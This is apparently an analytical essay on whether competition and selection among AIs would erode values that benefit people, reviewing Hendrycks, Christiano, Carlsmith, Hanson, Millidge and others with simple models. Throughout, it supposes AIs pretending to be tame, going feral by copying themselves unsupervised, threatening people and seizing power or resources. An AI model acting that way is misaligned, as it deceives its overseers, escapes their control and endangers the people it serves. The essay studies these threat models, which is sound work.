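The model assumes that the cost stays a constant share of growth, as it would for a giver that always devotes a tenth of its wealth to people. A giver that only keeps ten billion people fed and housed could instead face a fixed cost. If that cost starts at 10% of growth and stays the same while the economy keeps doubling, it falls to 5%, then 2.5%, and soon almost nothing. The givers then level off at about 98.9% of the population. Selection is therefore a much greater threat to people who want a lasting share of everything than to people who only want to live comfortably. However, the cost might not stay fixed, because people occupy land and use energy, and both could become more valuable to AIs as the economy grows.

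It also assumes that nobody punishes misers. If misers lose as much through fines or refused trade as givers spend on people, the odds stop falling. When givers spend only 1%, a very light penalty is enough, provided that the others lose little by punishing misers. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to Alexander's essay, attributes his pessimism to an apparent assumption that everyone is 100% selfish, and argues that niceness could win if people were 95% selfish. The remaining 5% could matter a great deal if agents used it to punish cheats, but selection would remove it if they used it only to be kind and got nothing in return.

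Finally, the model assumes that helping people brings no benefit. Today it does, because people pay for AI and provide things that AIs need. Hendrycks expects this to end because people will have little to offer AIs, just as people return favours to one another but rarely cooperate with ravens, which have little to offer them. Evolution can also favour helping relatives, if the benefit to them, multiplied by how closely related they are, exceeds the helper's loss. Hendrycks thinks people and AIs are too different for this to make AIs help people. Groups whose members help one another often beat groups that don't, but he expects groups made up only of AIs to beat mixed ones, just as a jury of adults would beat a jury of adults and toddlers.

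These are good reasons to expect AIs to need people less, but they don't show that helping people would put an AI at a large net disadvantage. If the disadvantage were a thousandth of a percent, selection would take a thousand times as long to remove the tendency to help as it would at 1%, and quite minor influences could outweigh selection.

### Wolves, dogs and breeders

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but argue that this does not imply AIs will be selfish. Dogs meet the same conditions, and breeders have made many of them gentle and obedient by letting dogs with those traits reproduce. A dog that has attacked someone often has no further offspring. Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks starts from a definition of natural selection that includes breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, where nobody chooses which individuals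 reproduce.

On their account, an animal is domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that test, AI is domesticated too. People decided which models to build, release and withdraw. GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and leaving slightly altered copies of itself. If people prefer obedient systems, obedience helps an AI spread. Similarly, cocker spaniels' genes spread because people like floppy ears, and describing the genes as manipulating people would add nothing to that explanation.

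Hendrycks had anticipated the comparison. He argued that breeders also compete, so they choose what keeps them in business rather than what they would ideally like. In terms of the model, suppose one company gives up 10% of its growth to make its AIs safer and its rival doesn't. The rival grows faster, even though both companies' AIs are fully domesticated. He also thinks AI has already followed this path. IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, ran on rules that people could inspect. Later systems learned for themselves and became more capable but much harder to understand.

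Boudry and Friederich reply that competition has made some dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and a reputation for carelessness can ruin them. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power, despite early fears that companies would cut corners, is now among the safest energy sources per unit of energy produced. They concede that AI is harder to regulate, because it has so many uses and its own makers don't fully understand how it works, but they point out that breeders bred tame animals without understanding genetics.

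The airline case is only partly reassuring. Passengers care about crashes because they are on the plane, and governments regulated the industry heavily. Both made safety profitable, so competition didn't work against it. An AI that harms its buyer will probably sell badly, but one that benefits its buyer at the expense of strangers may sell very well unless the law prevents it. Boudry and Friederich themselves warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe", since armies could breed AIs to be lethal, just as some breeders have produced vicious dogs.

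An AI that understood the selection process might also pretend to be tame. The authors answer that an AI would already need some selfish motive to do this, so deception can't explain where selfishness comes from. For selection to produce selfishness, AIs would have to become slightly more selfish over many generations without their designers noticing and correcting it. The authors know of no convincing reason to expect that. This is a fair objection to Hendrycks's account of how AI becomes selfish, but they accept that a deceptive AI could be just as dangerous if it arose another way.

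The domestication argument is less effective against Bostrom's scenarios, which don't depend on selfishness or aggression. A perfectly obedient AI may feel nothing and never play. Breeders preserve traits that they or their customers want, and a company buying an AI accountant has no obvious reason to pay extra for one that enjoys music. Domestication could therefore protect people from hostile AIs and still fill the world with minds whose lives have no worth of their own.

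Domestication also lasts only while people remain in control. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that it could be very dangerous if AIs "go feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing power and money. But they think that even then, very intelligent AIs would more likely plan their own development, so blind selection would matter less than it ever has.

But planning does not remove the pressure to win. An AI with foresight might see that its fondness for people, or for music, was about to make it lose a contest, and drop it before losing anything. Bostrom expected this, and thought it could eliminate such values much faster than selection would. Alternatively, AIs might be able to compete without giving up their values by copying the strategies of winners. In either case, whether the AIs are under pressure from rivals matters more than whether they can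 plan.

### Why the ocean is not full of one kind of plankton

Beren questions a different part of the argument, the claim that harsh competition removes everything except a single best way of reproducing. If it did, we should already see this in nature. Plankton live close to the Malthusian limit, in water that is much the same over vast distances, yet they are enormously varied, and no single kind has replaced the rest.

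He gives several reasons. An organism has limited energy, so it can't use the same energy for both speed and defence, and specialists do well. Getting better at one thing usually brings smaller and smaller gains. Every new species also creates openings for others, such as those that eat it or live on its waste. Parasites evolved even in Tierra, where programs did nothing but copy themselves.

The most important reason is frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's success depends on how common it is. When a species becomes very common, its enemies gain more by specialising against it, and its advantage shrinks. Suppose ruthless AIs grow 10% faster than others when they are rare, but lose two percentage points of that advantage for every tenth of the population they make up. At half the population their advantage is gone and their share stops rising, whereas in the earlier model they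 would have taken over completely.

This is a strong objection to the idea that competition must end in one uniform kind of AI, but it doesn't show that the variety will include anything people care about. Beren grants that plankton don't really have values. Thousands of species can differ in shape, diet and defences, and still all lack any trait that uses energy without any benefit. Separate caves, for example, may hold quite different fish, but the fish lose their eyes in all of them. Similarly, AIs could fill countless different roles in an economy, while in each role those that spent a little on people were outcompeted by otherwise identical ones that didn't.

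Frequency-dependent selection can protect a human value only if holding that value becomes more profitable as it becomes rarer. This is plausible for honesty, because when most traders cheat, one known for keeping its word can choose its partners and charge more. It is much less plausible for kindness to people who have nothing to trade, because their gratitude is worth no more to an AI when few others are kind.

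Beren argues more broadly that humans are a product of this kind of competition. Affection, play and curiosity all evolved among animals that were struggling to survive, so competition can't destroy everything we value. He also doubts that comfort would preserve values any better, since he expects them to drift when selection relaxes. Bostrom could accept all of this about the past, but his scenarios concern what happens once minds can copy themselves, rent their abilities and inspect one another, none of which our ancestors could do. Harsh competition has produced creatures that love their friends, but under conditions in which having friends helped them to survive.

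## Can agents with good values keep up with ruthless ones?

The selection model assumed that generous AIs spend part of their income on people throughout the race. An AI that wants a good future could instead invest everything until the race ends, as a ruthless rival would, and then spend the proceeds on good ends. It gives up no growth during the race, so selection doesn't work against it.

### Copying the winner

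In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano stated the idea in general form. He assumes that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has a matching strategy that wins them about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if, like money or energy, people can decide later what to use it for. The people need aligned AIs, because otherwise the misaligned AI could out-think them.

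The name "strategy-stealing" comes from a mathematical proof that the second player in the board game Hex can't have a winning strategy. If the second player had one, the first player could make any opening move and then follow the same strategy, and both players would win, which is impossible. The proof works only because an extra move never hurts in Hex. Christiano's version similarly depends on good values never putting an agent at a disadvantage.

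Suppose a hundred equally strong groups compete, and one is a misaligned AI that wants paperclips. If the other 99 compete as well as it does, symmetry suggests it ends up with about 1% of the future. In the selection model, givers who spent half their growth almost vanished by the time the economy used the Sun's entire output. Givers who waited to give would still have a 99% share, and they would have more to give. Even if giving slows growth by only 10%, an AI that waits ends up about 21 times as rich as one that gives all along.

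Space travel is an extreme case. Self-copying probes could spread as fast as possible and carry an instruction to build something worthwhile once they have nowhere left to go. If the instruction slowed them by one part in a trillion, they would be only a hundredth of a light-year behind probes without it after ten billion light-years. The disadvantage would never have time to add up, because the expansion of the universe puts everything beyond some distance out of reach.

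But patience protects influence and worth much better than it protects survival, because someone has to feed and defend people during the race. So even for an AI that postpones every other good end, it matters that human needs take few resources to meet.

Waiting to give resources away also works only if the competition eventually ends, so that an AI can keep what it has without using much of it. In a world with no room for more AIs, where new ones replace old ones, an AI that starts giving may lose ground to rivals that don't.

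The AI also has to keep its desire to stop growing eventually. Over many rounds of retraining, versions that have come to value growth for its own sake may do slightly better than versions that see it as a means. The AI could then end up unwilling to use what it has accumulated for the goals that growth was meant to serve.

### Races that everyone would like to stop

Carlsmith's talk *Can Goodness Compete?* (2025) separates two problems that he thinks people often confuse. The first is that some contests leave every party worse off than an available alternative would. The second is that good values are themselves a handicap in some contests, and would be even if those contests wasted nothing.

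An arms race is an example of the first kind. Two countries build weapons because each fears the other, though both would rather have fewer weapons and spend the money elsewhere. An agreement can therefore solve the problem if each can trust the other to keep it. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology will make such agreements easier to trust.

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) describes what could happen if civilisations spread through space without agreement. In Hanson's model, each colony grows at a star and then launches ships towards other stars. Nobody enforces claims to empty stars, so the first ship to arrive at one keeps it. Colonists vary in their values and act independently, and the descendants of the fastest colonists eventually hold the frontier.

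The average number of new colonies that each colony founds is

G = R / (C × A)

where R is what the colony has to spend on seeds, C is the cost of one seed, and A is the number it must launch for one to survive the journey. Suppose a colony waits until it can afford 1,000 seeds, and one in a hundred survives. It founds ten colonies. A rival that leaves as soon as it can afford 100 seeds founds only one, but sets off earlier. As long as G is above 1, colonists can give up some numbers for more speed, so at the very front G falls to 1. Each colony grows enormously, only to replace itself once, and nearly all the ships it builds are lost on the way.

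Hanson didn't estimate what fraction of the universe's resources the race destroys, though the title suggests that it's most of them. In his model, vast resources remain unused behind the frontier, because the few stragglers hurry to catch up instead of developing what they have.

Physics also limits how much fuel is worth burning. On a journey of 100 light-years, going from 99% to 99.9% of the speed of light takes about 3.5 times as much energy and saves 11 months. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% more than triples the energy again and saves 33 days. Colonists might still burn a lot of fuel by sending more ships instead of faster ones, so the argument makes total waste less likely but doesn't rule it out.

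A commenter in a debate about the paper offered a simpler model. Two AIs each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each chooses how much of its half to burn, and wins a share of the second galaxy in proportion to what it burned. If the first AI burns a and the second burns b, the first ends up with

½ − a + a/(a + b)

Neither can improve its result once each burns a quarter of a galaxy. They then split the second galaxy evenly, and each has three-quarters of a galaxy. If they had agreed to split the second galaxy without a race, each would have had a whole galaxy.

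### Agents that want the race itself

The agreement depends on both AIs wanting to use galaxies for some further purpose. A paperclip maximiser does, because it can't make paperclips from metal it has burned as fuel. But a power-maximiser wants growth and resources for their own sake. Carlsmith calls such agents "locusts", though he later regretted the word because it makes them sound like pests.

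If the second AI in the model is a power-maximiser that regards its half-galaxy only as fuel, it burns the whole half-galaxy. The table shows the first AI's outcome in this case, measured in galaxies.

| Situation | First AI burns | Wins of the second galaxy | Has left to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both want to use galaxies, and they agree not to race | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Both want to use galaxies, but they race | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
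| The rival is a power-maximiser, and the first AI makes its best reply | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| The rival is a power-maximiser, and the first AI copies it | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The last row shows how strategy-stealing fails. The AI can copy the power-maximiser and win an equal share of the second galaxy, but only by burning everything it already had. It does better by accepting a smaller share, which leaves the power-maximiser with 71% of the new territory and a stronger position in the next race.

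No agreement can stop the burning, because the power-maximiser doesn't see it as a loss. An offer of "I'll stop if you stop" gives it nothing it wants. Likewise, it has no reason to end an arms race if it likes building weapons. Carlsmith adds that setting a good example doesn't help either, just as it doesn't help to cooperate with a program that always cheats. A power-maximiser might still accept a border if war would slow its growth, but only until it expected to gain by attacking.

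He concedes that the example is slightly unfair, because he can choose, from all possible values, the ones most likely to beat good values. Real competitors come from a narrower range, which might not include a pure power-maximiser. There may also be no single scale of competitiveness, just as a shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses to it on land.

Even an agent that isn't a pure power-maximiser can cause trouble. An AI that values growth slightly for its own sake will use up slightly more resources than others would, and if that helps it win, later AIs may value growth more. So a race that an agreement could have stopped at the start may produce competitors that no longer want to stop. In later work, Hanson (2008) argued that the kinds of colonists who prevail will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. If he is right, agreement is most valuable early,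 while most competitors still want something other than the race.

### Other ways in which good values can cost an agent the contest

An AI with moral limits may refuse to lie, steal or break a promise even when that would help it win. Carlsmith sees no guarantee that it will win anyway, as heroes often do in fiction. The strategy-stealing assumption comes from people who judge actions mainly by their results. On that view, two AIs with different values can behave identically until they have finished gathering resources. But an AI that refuses to do certain things can't copy a strategy that requires them.

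The winning strategy may also cause the harm that a good agent wants to prevent. If the most productive workers were minds that suffered constantly, an AI that cared about suffering would have to either create such minds or fall behind. Political systems pose a similar risk. Carlsmith considers the success of liberal democracies over about a century weak evidence that freedom will remain competitive among all the arrangements that advanced technology could make possible.

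A willingness to risk disaster can be an advantage too. One commenter illustrated this with a game between a cautious player and a ruthless one. Both value their own victory at 3 and mutual destruction at 0, but the cautious player values its rival's victory at 2, while the ruthless player values it at 0. The cautious player moves first. It can surrender, press a button that gives it a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of destroying both players, or pass the button to its rival, who then has the same choices. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

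The ruthless player would press the button, because a 60% chance of winning is better than 50%. The cautious player can foresee this, so passing is worth only 1.2 to it (60% of 2). Pressing the button is worth 1.8 and surrendering is worth 2. It therefore surrenders at once, even though it has the same weapon and the first move. It loses because, unlike the ruthless player, it would rather see its rival win than risk destroying everything.

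Protecting people creates a more direct weakness. Christiano gives the example of a misaligned AI that threatens to kill people. The people's own AIs can't make an equivalent threat if their rival has no fragile creatures to protect. For example, a rival could threaten a whole city with an engineered disease that wouldn't harm a data centre. The good AI could move people into sealed shelters, but protecting them would then take more resources and their lives would be worse.

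An agent that cares about its values has to keep them from drifting, which takes effort that an agent indifferent to its successors' values can save. Copying errors are easy to correct. If each of three copies of an instruction has an independent one-in-a-million chance of the same error, a majority vote fails only about three times in a trillion. Supervising how an AI changes as it learns is much harder, and it could slow learning in exactly the fields where rivals learn fastest.

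Some values may spread more easily by persuasion, whatever their merits. Others may win because their holders act without stopping to think. In a race to launch probes, for example, a less thoughtful civilisation could leave while another spends a century discussing what it wants from space.

People's own mistakes may matter as much as their principles. Wei Dai, who debated the assumption with Christiano, argued that an AI that defers to its owner will share the owner's errors, while a misaligned AI can pursue its goals without that interference. Christiano replied that a sensible owner would ask the AI to make money and keep the owner in control of it, rather than ask for something as narrow as starting a car company. The AI could then work out how to do that. This answers part of the objection, but only if owners ask for the right thing. Christiano worried that people might hand their resources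 to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time.

They also disagreed about people who care little for the distant future. Christiano thought this would give patient misaligned AIs a one-time advantage, after which the contest would be even again. Dai answered that one loss could forfeit much of the future's value. For example, if people sold half of what they owned to enjoy themselves this century, the buyers could keep that half for good.

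### How much could power-maximisers take?

The damage from competition depends heavily on whether those who reach a region of space first can hold it with few resources against attackers who have to cross enormous distances. If so, patient AIs can eventually stop competing and use their resources for what they value.

One reader of Carlsmith's talk guessed that space is perhaps 80% likely to favour defenders over attackers, and that ignoring power-maximisers altogether would lose about 20% of the value of the future. Carlsmith says he isn't an expert on the physics of settling space, but he is struck by how confidently people tell him that defence will win.

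The calculation also assumes that everything is lost if attack is easier and nothing is lost if defence is easier. The second assumption is too optimistic, because power-maximisers would keep whatever they reached first. If they began with 10% of all resources and expanded as fast as everyone else, they would hold about 10% of space without winning a battle. With the reader's odds, the expected loss would then be 28%.

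Defence might be harder than the distances suggest. The most efficient structures for collecting a star's energy might be huge and unable to dodge an attack, so defenders would have to build something less productive. Another reply to Carlsmith mentioned vacuum decay, a hypothetical process in which a more stable form of empty space spreads and destroys everything it reaches. If agents could trigger it, even one with very few resources could threaten all the others. Distance would give little protection, and no amount of growth would make the others safe.

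### What a ruthless world might contain

Carlsmith thinks power-maximisers would need to be highly intelligent and keep learning, because they would have to build spaceships, solve new problems and defend themselves against clever rivals. He thinks the common picture of ruthless agents winning, as the spread of a mindless grey slime, underestimates them. When an audience member suggested that a simple self-copying blight might be enough, Carlsmith agreed it was possible but doubted it would last against intelligent competition.

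Whether such agents would be conscious is an open question. If any mind that can model itself and reflect on its own states is conscious, a ruthless world would contain many conscious agents. If consciousness depends on some detail of animal brains that an efficient machine doesn't need, it might contain none. Whether the agents would feel pleasure is harder to judge. Pleasure might accompany getting what one wants, but an AI could perhaps pursue goals well without enjoying anything.

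Carlsmith is less hopeful about beauty and love. He doubts that beauty is just good function, as some people think it is in a running gazelle, because missiles also function well and he doesn't find them very beautiful. Agents may keep cooperating because it is useful, but that gives them no reason to be kind to the weak.

A ruthless world might at least be as varied as plankton, whereas much of the horror of a universe full of paperclips comes from its repetition. Carlsmith suggests we might feel about a ruthless world roughly as we feel about nature, which some people admire and others find appalling. This isn't very comforting, since nature contains a great deal of suffering and the ruthless world would still have wars.

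His main worry, which resembles Bostrom's, is that things that used to go together, such as intelligence and consciousness, may separate once competition rewards only one of them. He finds it plausible that unlimited competition would be very bad, and he considers that reason enough not to simply let it happen. This seems right even to someone optimistic about machine consciousness, because if unlimited competition does eliminate consciousness, nobody may remain who would want to bring it back.

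Markets wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because they give buyers what they want in proportion to what they can pay. Two unconscious AIs, one that wants staples and another that wants paperclips, could trade for a billion years and each get more of what it wants without any conscious being benefiting.

### Would having many AIs make small errors less costly?

The ruthless agents might be AIs that mean well by their own standards but whose makers got their values slightly wrong. Value fragility is the claim that when powerful agents pursue slightly different values to the extreme, they produce very different futures, and the best future by one set of values is nearly worthless by the other.

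Suppose a company wants an AI to protect people's health, but the AI learns to value only how long they live. In an ordinary hospital, it gives much the same advice as a good doctor, because the two goals favor the same choices in most everyday situations. The difference matters once the AI has enough power to make choices that nobody has had before. With control over the whole world, for example, it might keep everyone unconscious in a tank for a thousand years.

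In a separate essay, Carlsmith looked for reasons why having many competing AIs might make this less of a problem, and didn't find a strong one. If they divided the universe and each pursued its own goal, one might fill its region with paperclips and another with staples. AIs that merged their goals or bargained until they acted as one could be just as extreme. Rivals might stop any AI from getting everything it wants, but that wouldn't give it better goals. He also considered whether AIs with different values might produce something healthier by constantly having to deal with one another. He thinks this is worth exploring, but it isn't clear why the result would be better for people whose values none of the AIs share.

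One hope is that, among many AIs, at least one will have the right values. If each of 100 equally powerful AIs has an independent 1% chance of having them, there is a 63% chance that at least one does. But the average share of power held by AIs with the right values is still 1%, the same as if a single AI with a 1% chance ruled alone. Having many AIs replaces a small chance of getting everything with a good chance of getting a little. Someone who wants as much of the universe as possible to go well gains nothing from this, but someone who would be content with one safe and happy planet gains a great deal, provided that the AI with the right values can keep its share.

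The claim of fragility may be too strong. Paperclips are an extreme example because they have almost no value to people. Carlsmith contrasts this example with AIs that try to be helpful, harmless and honest but have slightly odd ideas of what those words mean. It is much less clear how much power such AIs would need before their behaviour became disastrous. Rivals could help by limiting these AIs to the range where odd values and good ones still favour the same choices, but only if the rivals block extreme choices and don't make extreme choices of their own.

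Fragility can also make conflict more likely. If a future run by people looks nearly worthless to an AI, the AI has more to gain by seizing power, just as people have more to lose if it succeeds. Having many AIs reduces this temptation somewhat, because an AI that needed others' help to take over would have to share the gains.

### Does the future have to be human?

Some people deny that losing human values would be a tragedy. At a party in 2015, Google's co-founder Larry Page reportedly called Elon Musk a "specieist" for preferring people to future digital life. Effective accelerationists, who want technology to advance as fast as possible, say on their website that they have "no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure".

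In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Scott Alexander writes that his answer depends on what the successors are like. In his optimistic story, AIs have hopes and dreams, quarrel about politics, build monuments and remember people fondly. They make art, though it means no more to us than *Ulysses* would to a caveman. In his pessimistic story, an unconscious paperclip maximiser kills everyone and erases all human records because the records are made of atoms it can use.

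He expects something in between by default, and how he feels about it would depend on several properties. A future without consciousness might be a total loss. He would find AIs more acceptable as successors if they were distinct individuals rather than one hive mind, and he doubts that a million copies of a model working together would count as a nation. Curiosity would partly survive, since even a paperclip maximiser has to study physics. Music might not, because it may be a by-product of how human brains happen to work.

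This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that whatever replaces us must be better because it is more intelligent. It is weaker against someone who accepts all those conditions and still sees nothing special about human beings. To answer that person, Alexander imagines an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are, and are conscious individuals with hopes of their own. He expects that even Page would want people to defend themselves. He argues that calling this prejudice would be as strange as calling Native Americans racist for not wanting colonists to wipe them out.

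The example shows that people may resist being killed, however admirable the killers are. It doesn't show that the aliens' future would be worth less than ours. Someone could consistently think that a universe of happy AIs would be wonderful and that murdering eight billion people to create it would be wrong. Alexander's objection also doesn't apply if humanity gradually dwindles by choice, as it might in his optimistic story. He says he would be most willing to accept replacement by AIs that didn't use force. But AIs that win by taking whatever they can are the least likely to respect people's lives or property, so a ruthless contest puts the successors he could accept at a disadvantage.

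## Could competition produce values that people recognise?

Carlsmith's power-maximisers win by dropping everything that doesn't help them grow. Allies do help, and alliances depend on trust. In a talk in San Diego in December 2025, Beren Millidge used this to argue that competing AIs might develop values such as loyalty and fairness even if nobody built them in, because similar pressures produced those values in people. It would be good news if AIs' values resembled human ones, but the resemblance wouldn't by itself keep people alive or give them any influence.

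### From competition to kindness

Human values evolved under harsh competition, and Beren's main explanation is that competition rewards cooperation. Suppose ten people are fighting over a valley and five form an alliance. The five can defeat the others one at a time, unless the others also unite. After many such contests, most survivors descend from people who were good at working together. This happens even if everyone cares only about their own children.

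But any member of an alliance can take a share of the winnings without doing the work. Beren thinks many human drives exist to deal with this problem. Affection leads animals to help companions who will help them in turn, and anger leads them to punish cheats. Envy turns people against anyone becoming powerful enough to ignore everybody else. Play and curiosity get an animal to try new things and learn from them, which would be useful even if it lived alone.

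These drives work best among individuals who know one another. A city of strangers also needs rules that people can teach, and Beren thinks ideals such as charity, honour and justice came from this need. Each generation made these ideals a little more abstract, until philosophers arrived at theories such as utilitarianism, which judges actions by their effect on everyone's welfare. He sees liberalism as a similar invention, which lets people who disagree about religion trade and live under one government. He thinks it helped liberal societies outcompete most others in the 18th and 19th centuries.

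This account doesn't depend on having a human body. Cooperation has evolved independently many times, so a society of AIs might develop similar forms of it, just as birds and bats evolved wings separately.

The comparison with wings also suggests a limit to the resemblance. A bird's wing is made of feathers and a bat's of stretched skin, and they are alike mainly because both are good for flying. AIs might likewise need something that serves the same function as affection but doesn't resemble it in any other way.

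### How people come to hold values

In *The Computational Anatomy of Human Values* (2023), Beren proposes an explanation of how evolved drives and taught ideals combine in one brain. He calls it highly speculative. The explanation relies on two kinds of learning that AI developers also use.

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeats whatever has brought it rewards. People are born finding things like food, water and warmth rewarding. In unsupervised learning, the brain learns to predict what it will see and hear next, including what other people will say. A child picks up concepts such as "fair" and "cowardly" partly because they help her predict what others will praise or condemn.

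The two kinds of learning then connect. The child hears people call sharing good and sees them smile at her when she shares. Eventually her brain attaches reward to the idea of sharing, so she may share even when nobody is watching. This is how someone can come to want justice, although no nerve detects it.

Learned ideals have the most influence when basic needs are not pressing. Someone with enough to eat has fewer urgent signals to follow than someone who is starving, so they ask what they *should* do and take much of the answer from their culture. Beren adds that cultural roles start to collapse when following them requires great sacrifice or threatens basic needs. In a separate comment, he notes that people hardly ever ignore hunger for long but often fall short of their morals, and suggests this is because morality has no inborn drive of its own.

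This account probably understates the inborn part, since well-fed people still crave status and company. But if it is roughly right, it is encouraging for alignment, because a language model trained on human writing should learn our moral concepts much as a child does. Developers could then reward it for acting on those concepts without also giving it fear, hunger or a wish to dominate, so it could follow the morals people profess rather than copy how they behave.

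Beren's account is less encouraging for the argument about competition. Beren expects learned ideals to give way when basic needs are pressing, as they always are near the Malthusian limit. People under such pressure still have inborn affection for their families and friends, but an AI that learned its values from text might have the ideals without any such drives beneath them. Developers would have to make its ideals as firm as hunger is in people, and nobody has shown that this is possible for an AI fighting for its survival.

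AIs could acquire drives if they evolved. Boudry and Friederich describe a 2019 argument by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun that there is no reason to expect a drive for dominance in machines that did not evolve by natural selection. By the same reasoning, such machines would have no inborn affection either. Beren thinks AIs would develop selfish drives if developers bred them by letting them compete for survival in a simulation. So evolution, the process most likely to give AIs something like affection, might also give them something like ambition.

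### A darker view in 2023

In *Composable latent spaces BCIs modular minds* (2023), Beren was much less hopeful about competition. He gave reasons for doubting that one AI would dominate, but wrote that selection and competition would "naturally warp value schemes towards whatever is adaptive". He compared populations of AIs to bacteria, which multiply quickly to use any available energy and pass genes directly to one another. People need far more energy and take many years to raise a child, so they would lose an evolutionary contest.

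He thought the only way to preserve chosen values was to stop evolution from having much effect by removing at least one of the conditions it depends on. A state survives by keeping a monopoly on force, and he argued that humanity could likewise stay in control only with a "monopoly on agency". People would have to closely control AIs that act on goals and prevent large populations of "wild agents" from multiplying.

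In the talk, Beren still assumes that competition shapes values, but he reaches a different conclusion about which values it favours. In 2023 he emphasised fast copying. By the end of 2025 he thought cooperation might be one of the most successful strategies for AIs, so competition could produce some values that people admire.

This is a smaller change than it first appears, because the post is mainly about whether people keep control, while the talk is mainly about what the AIs will be like. AIs could become loyal and fair to one another and still outcompete people for all the reasons he gave in 2023. Even in *The Computational Anatomy of Human Values*, he expected AIs to take part in the evolution of values and probably come to dominate it, if people succeeded in aligning them.

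### Six conditions for cooperative values

Beren doesn't expect cooperative values to appear everywhere. He lists six conditions for them, and AIs might meet some better than people do and others much worse.

For competition to produce values that people recognise, agents need roughly equal power, so that a group can restrain any one of its members. The close race between laboratories suggests that the strongest AIs might start out roughly equal to each other, but AIs and people are unlikely to stay equal for long. A commenter on the talk pointed out that competition produced kindness among humans of similar power, but that humans' treatment of other species is not encouraging.

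The agents must also have something to gain from one another. People want many different things at different times, so they can make many deals. An AI that cares only about paperclips and one that cares only about staplers would have fewer deals to make. They could still swap spare iron for spare energy, but each would ultimately want all the matter within reach for its own product.

Beren's third condition is that agents need to prevent cheating. AIs that could read one another's minds might not need to, so their world could be more cooperative than ours but have fewer recognisably human values.

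Memory and reputation discourage cheating when others will hear about it. AIs could still remember an offence after 60 years, when people would have forgotten it. But a reputation has to be attached to an identifiable agent. An AI could cheat, delete itself and return as a fresh copy under a new name, unless others could recognise its code or hold its owner responsible. A copy that runs for only an hour also has no reason to protect its reputation unless it cares what happens to later copies.

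Good communication lets agents negotiate and settle disputes. AIs might send one another their internal representations without turning them into words. That would make cooperation among AIs much easier than cooperation among people, but also make people slow and awkward partners for AIs.

Finally, Beren thinks agents have moral values partly because their computing power is limited. On his view, "do not steal" is a shortcut. Theft usually brings retaliation, and people can't reliably work out the exceptions, so it is safer to follow the rule. An AI that could work them out wouldn't need the rule. It might keep every promise for a thousand years, but only because it had calculated each time that breaking one wouldn't benefit it. Such calculations may be hard, because the AI would have to predict other AIs as clever as itself.

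### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Game theory gives a more exact account of when selfish agents cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or cheat. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, a player scores more by cheating, whatever the other does, so two selfish players get 1 point each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

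The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that repetition lets players use each move to reward or punish earlier ones. Suppose that after every round there is a chance p of another, and that each player threatens to cheat forever if the other cheats once. A player who always cooperates gets 3 points a round, or 3/(1−p) in total on average. One who cheats gets 5 points now and 1 in every later round. Cooperation is at least as good when

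3/(1−p) ≥ 5 + p/(1−p)

which simplifies to p ≥ 1/2.

| Chance of another round | Average total from cooperating | Average total from cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 5 |
| 25% | 4 | 5.3 |
| 50% | 6 | 6 |
| 75% | 12 | 8 |
| 90% | 30 | 14 |

Long lives favour cooperation because players can punish cheating in later rounds. If both players know which round is the last, they will cheat in it. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning carries back to the first round. AIs with no fixed lifespan might avoid this problem.

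Permanent retaliation is harsh, since a single misunderstanding would end cooperation for good. *The Morality and Practicality of Tit for Tat* describes a more forgiving strategy, tit-for-tat, which begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move. In the transcript of Beren's talk, the strategy begins by *not* cooperating, which is apparently a slip. The first move matters because two players who began by cheating and then strictly copied each other would cheat forever.

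Forgiveness also weakens the threat of punishment. Against tit-for-tat, a player can cheat once, accept one round of punishment and then return to cooperation. It scores 5 and then 0, instead of 3 and then 3. If the second round happens with probability p, cheating has no advantage only when 3 + 3p ≥ 5, so p must be at least two-thirds.

Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If everyone else always cheats, a player gains nothing by cooperating. Suppose AIs meet in random pairs, and some always cheat while the rest cooperate until their partner cheats. If the chance of another round is 90%, the cooperators do better on average once they are more than about 6% of the population. If it is 60%, they need to be more than half. The same rules of competition can therefore lead to widespread cooperation or widespread cheating, depending on how many cooperators there are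 at the start.

### Partners who cannot retaliate

The result depends on each player being able to make cheating costly for the other. Let T be what an AI gets in the round when it cheats people, R what it gets in each round of cooperation, and P what it gets in each round after they retaliate. If cooperation is worth more to the AI than the period of retaliation, it holds when

p ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

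Otherwise, no chance of future dealings is high enough. The table applies this to several possible relationships between an AI and people.

| What people can do | T | R | P | Chance of another round needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and retaliate as equals | 5 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| Retaliate only weakly | 5 | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| Not retaliate at all | 5 | 3 | 5 | None is high enough |
| Offer only a little | 5 | 1.5 | 1 | 88% |
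| Offer nothing | 5 | 1 | 1 | None is high enough |

If people can't retaliate, the AI can take 5 points in every round. If people have nothing to offer, the AI loses nothing when they refuse to deal with it. A longer future doesn't help in either case, so the long lives that could make AIs trustworthy to one another don't protect people.

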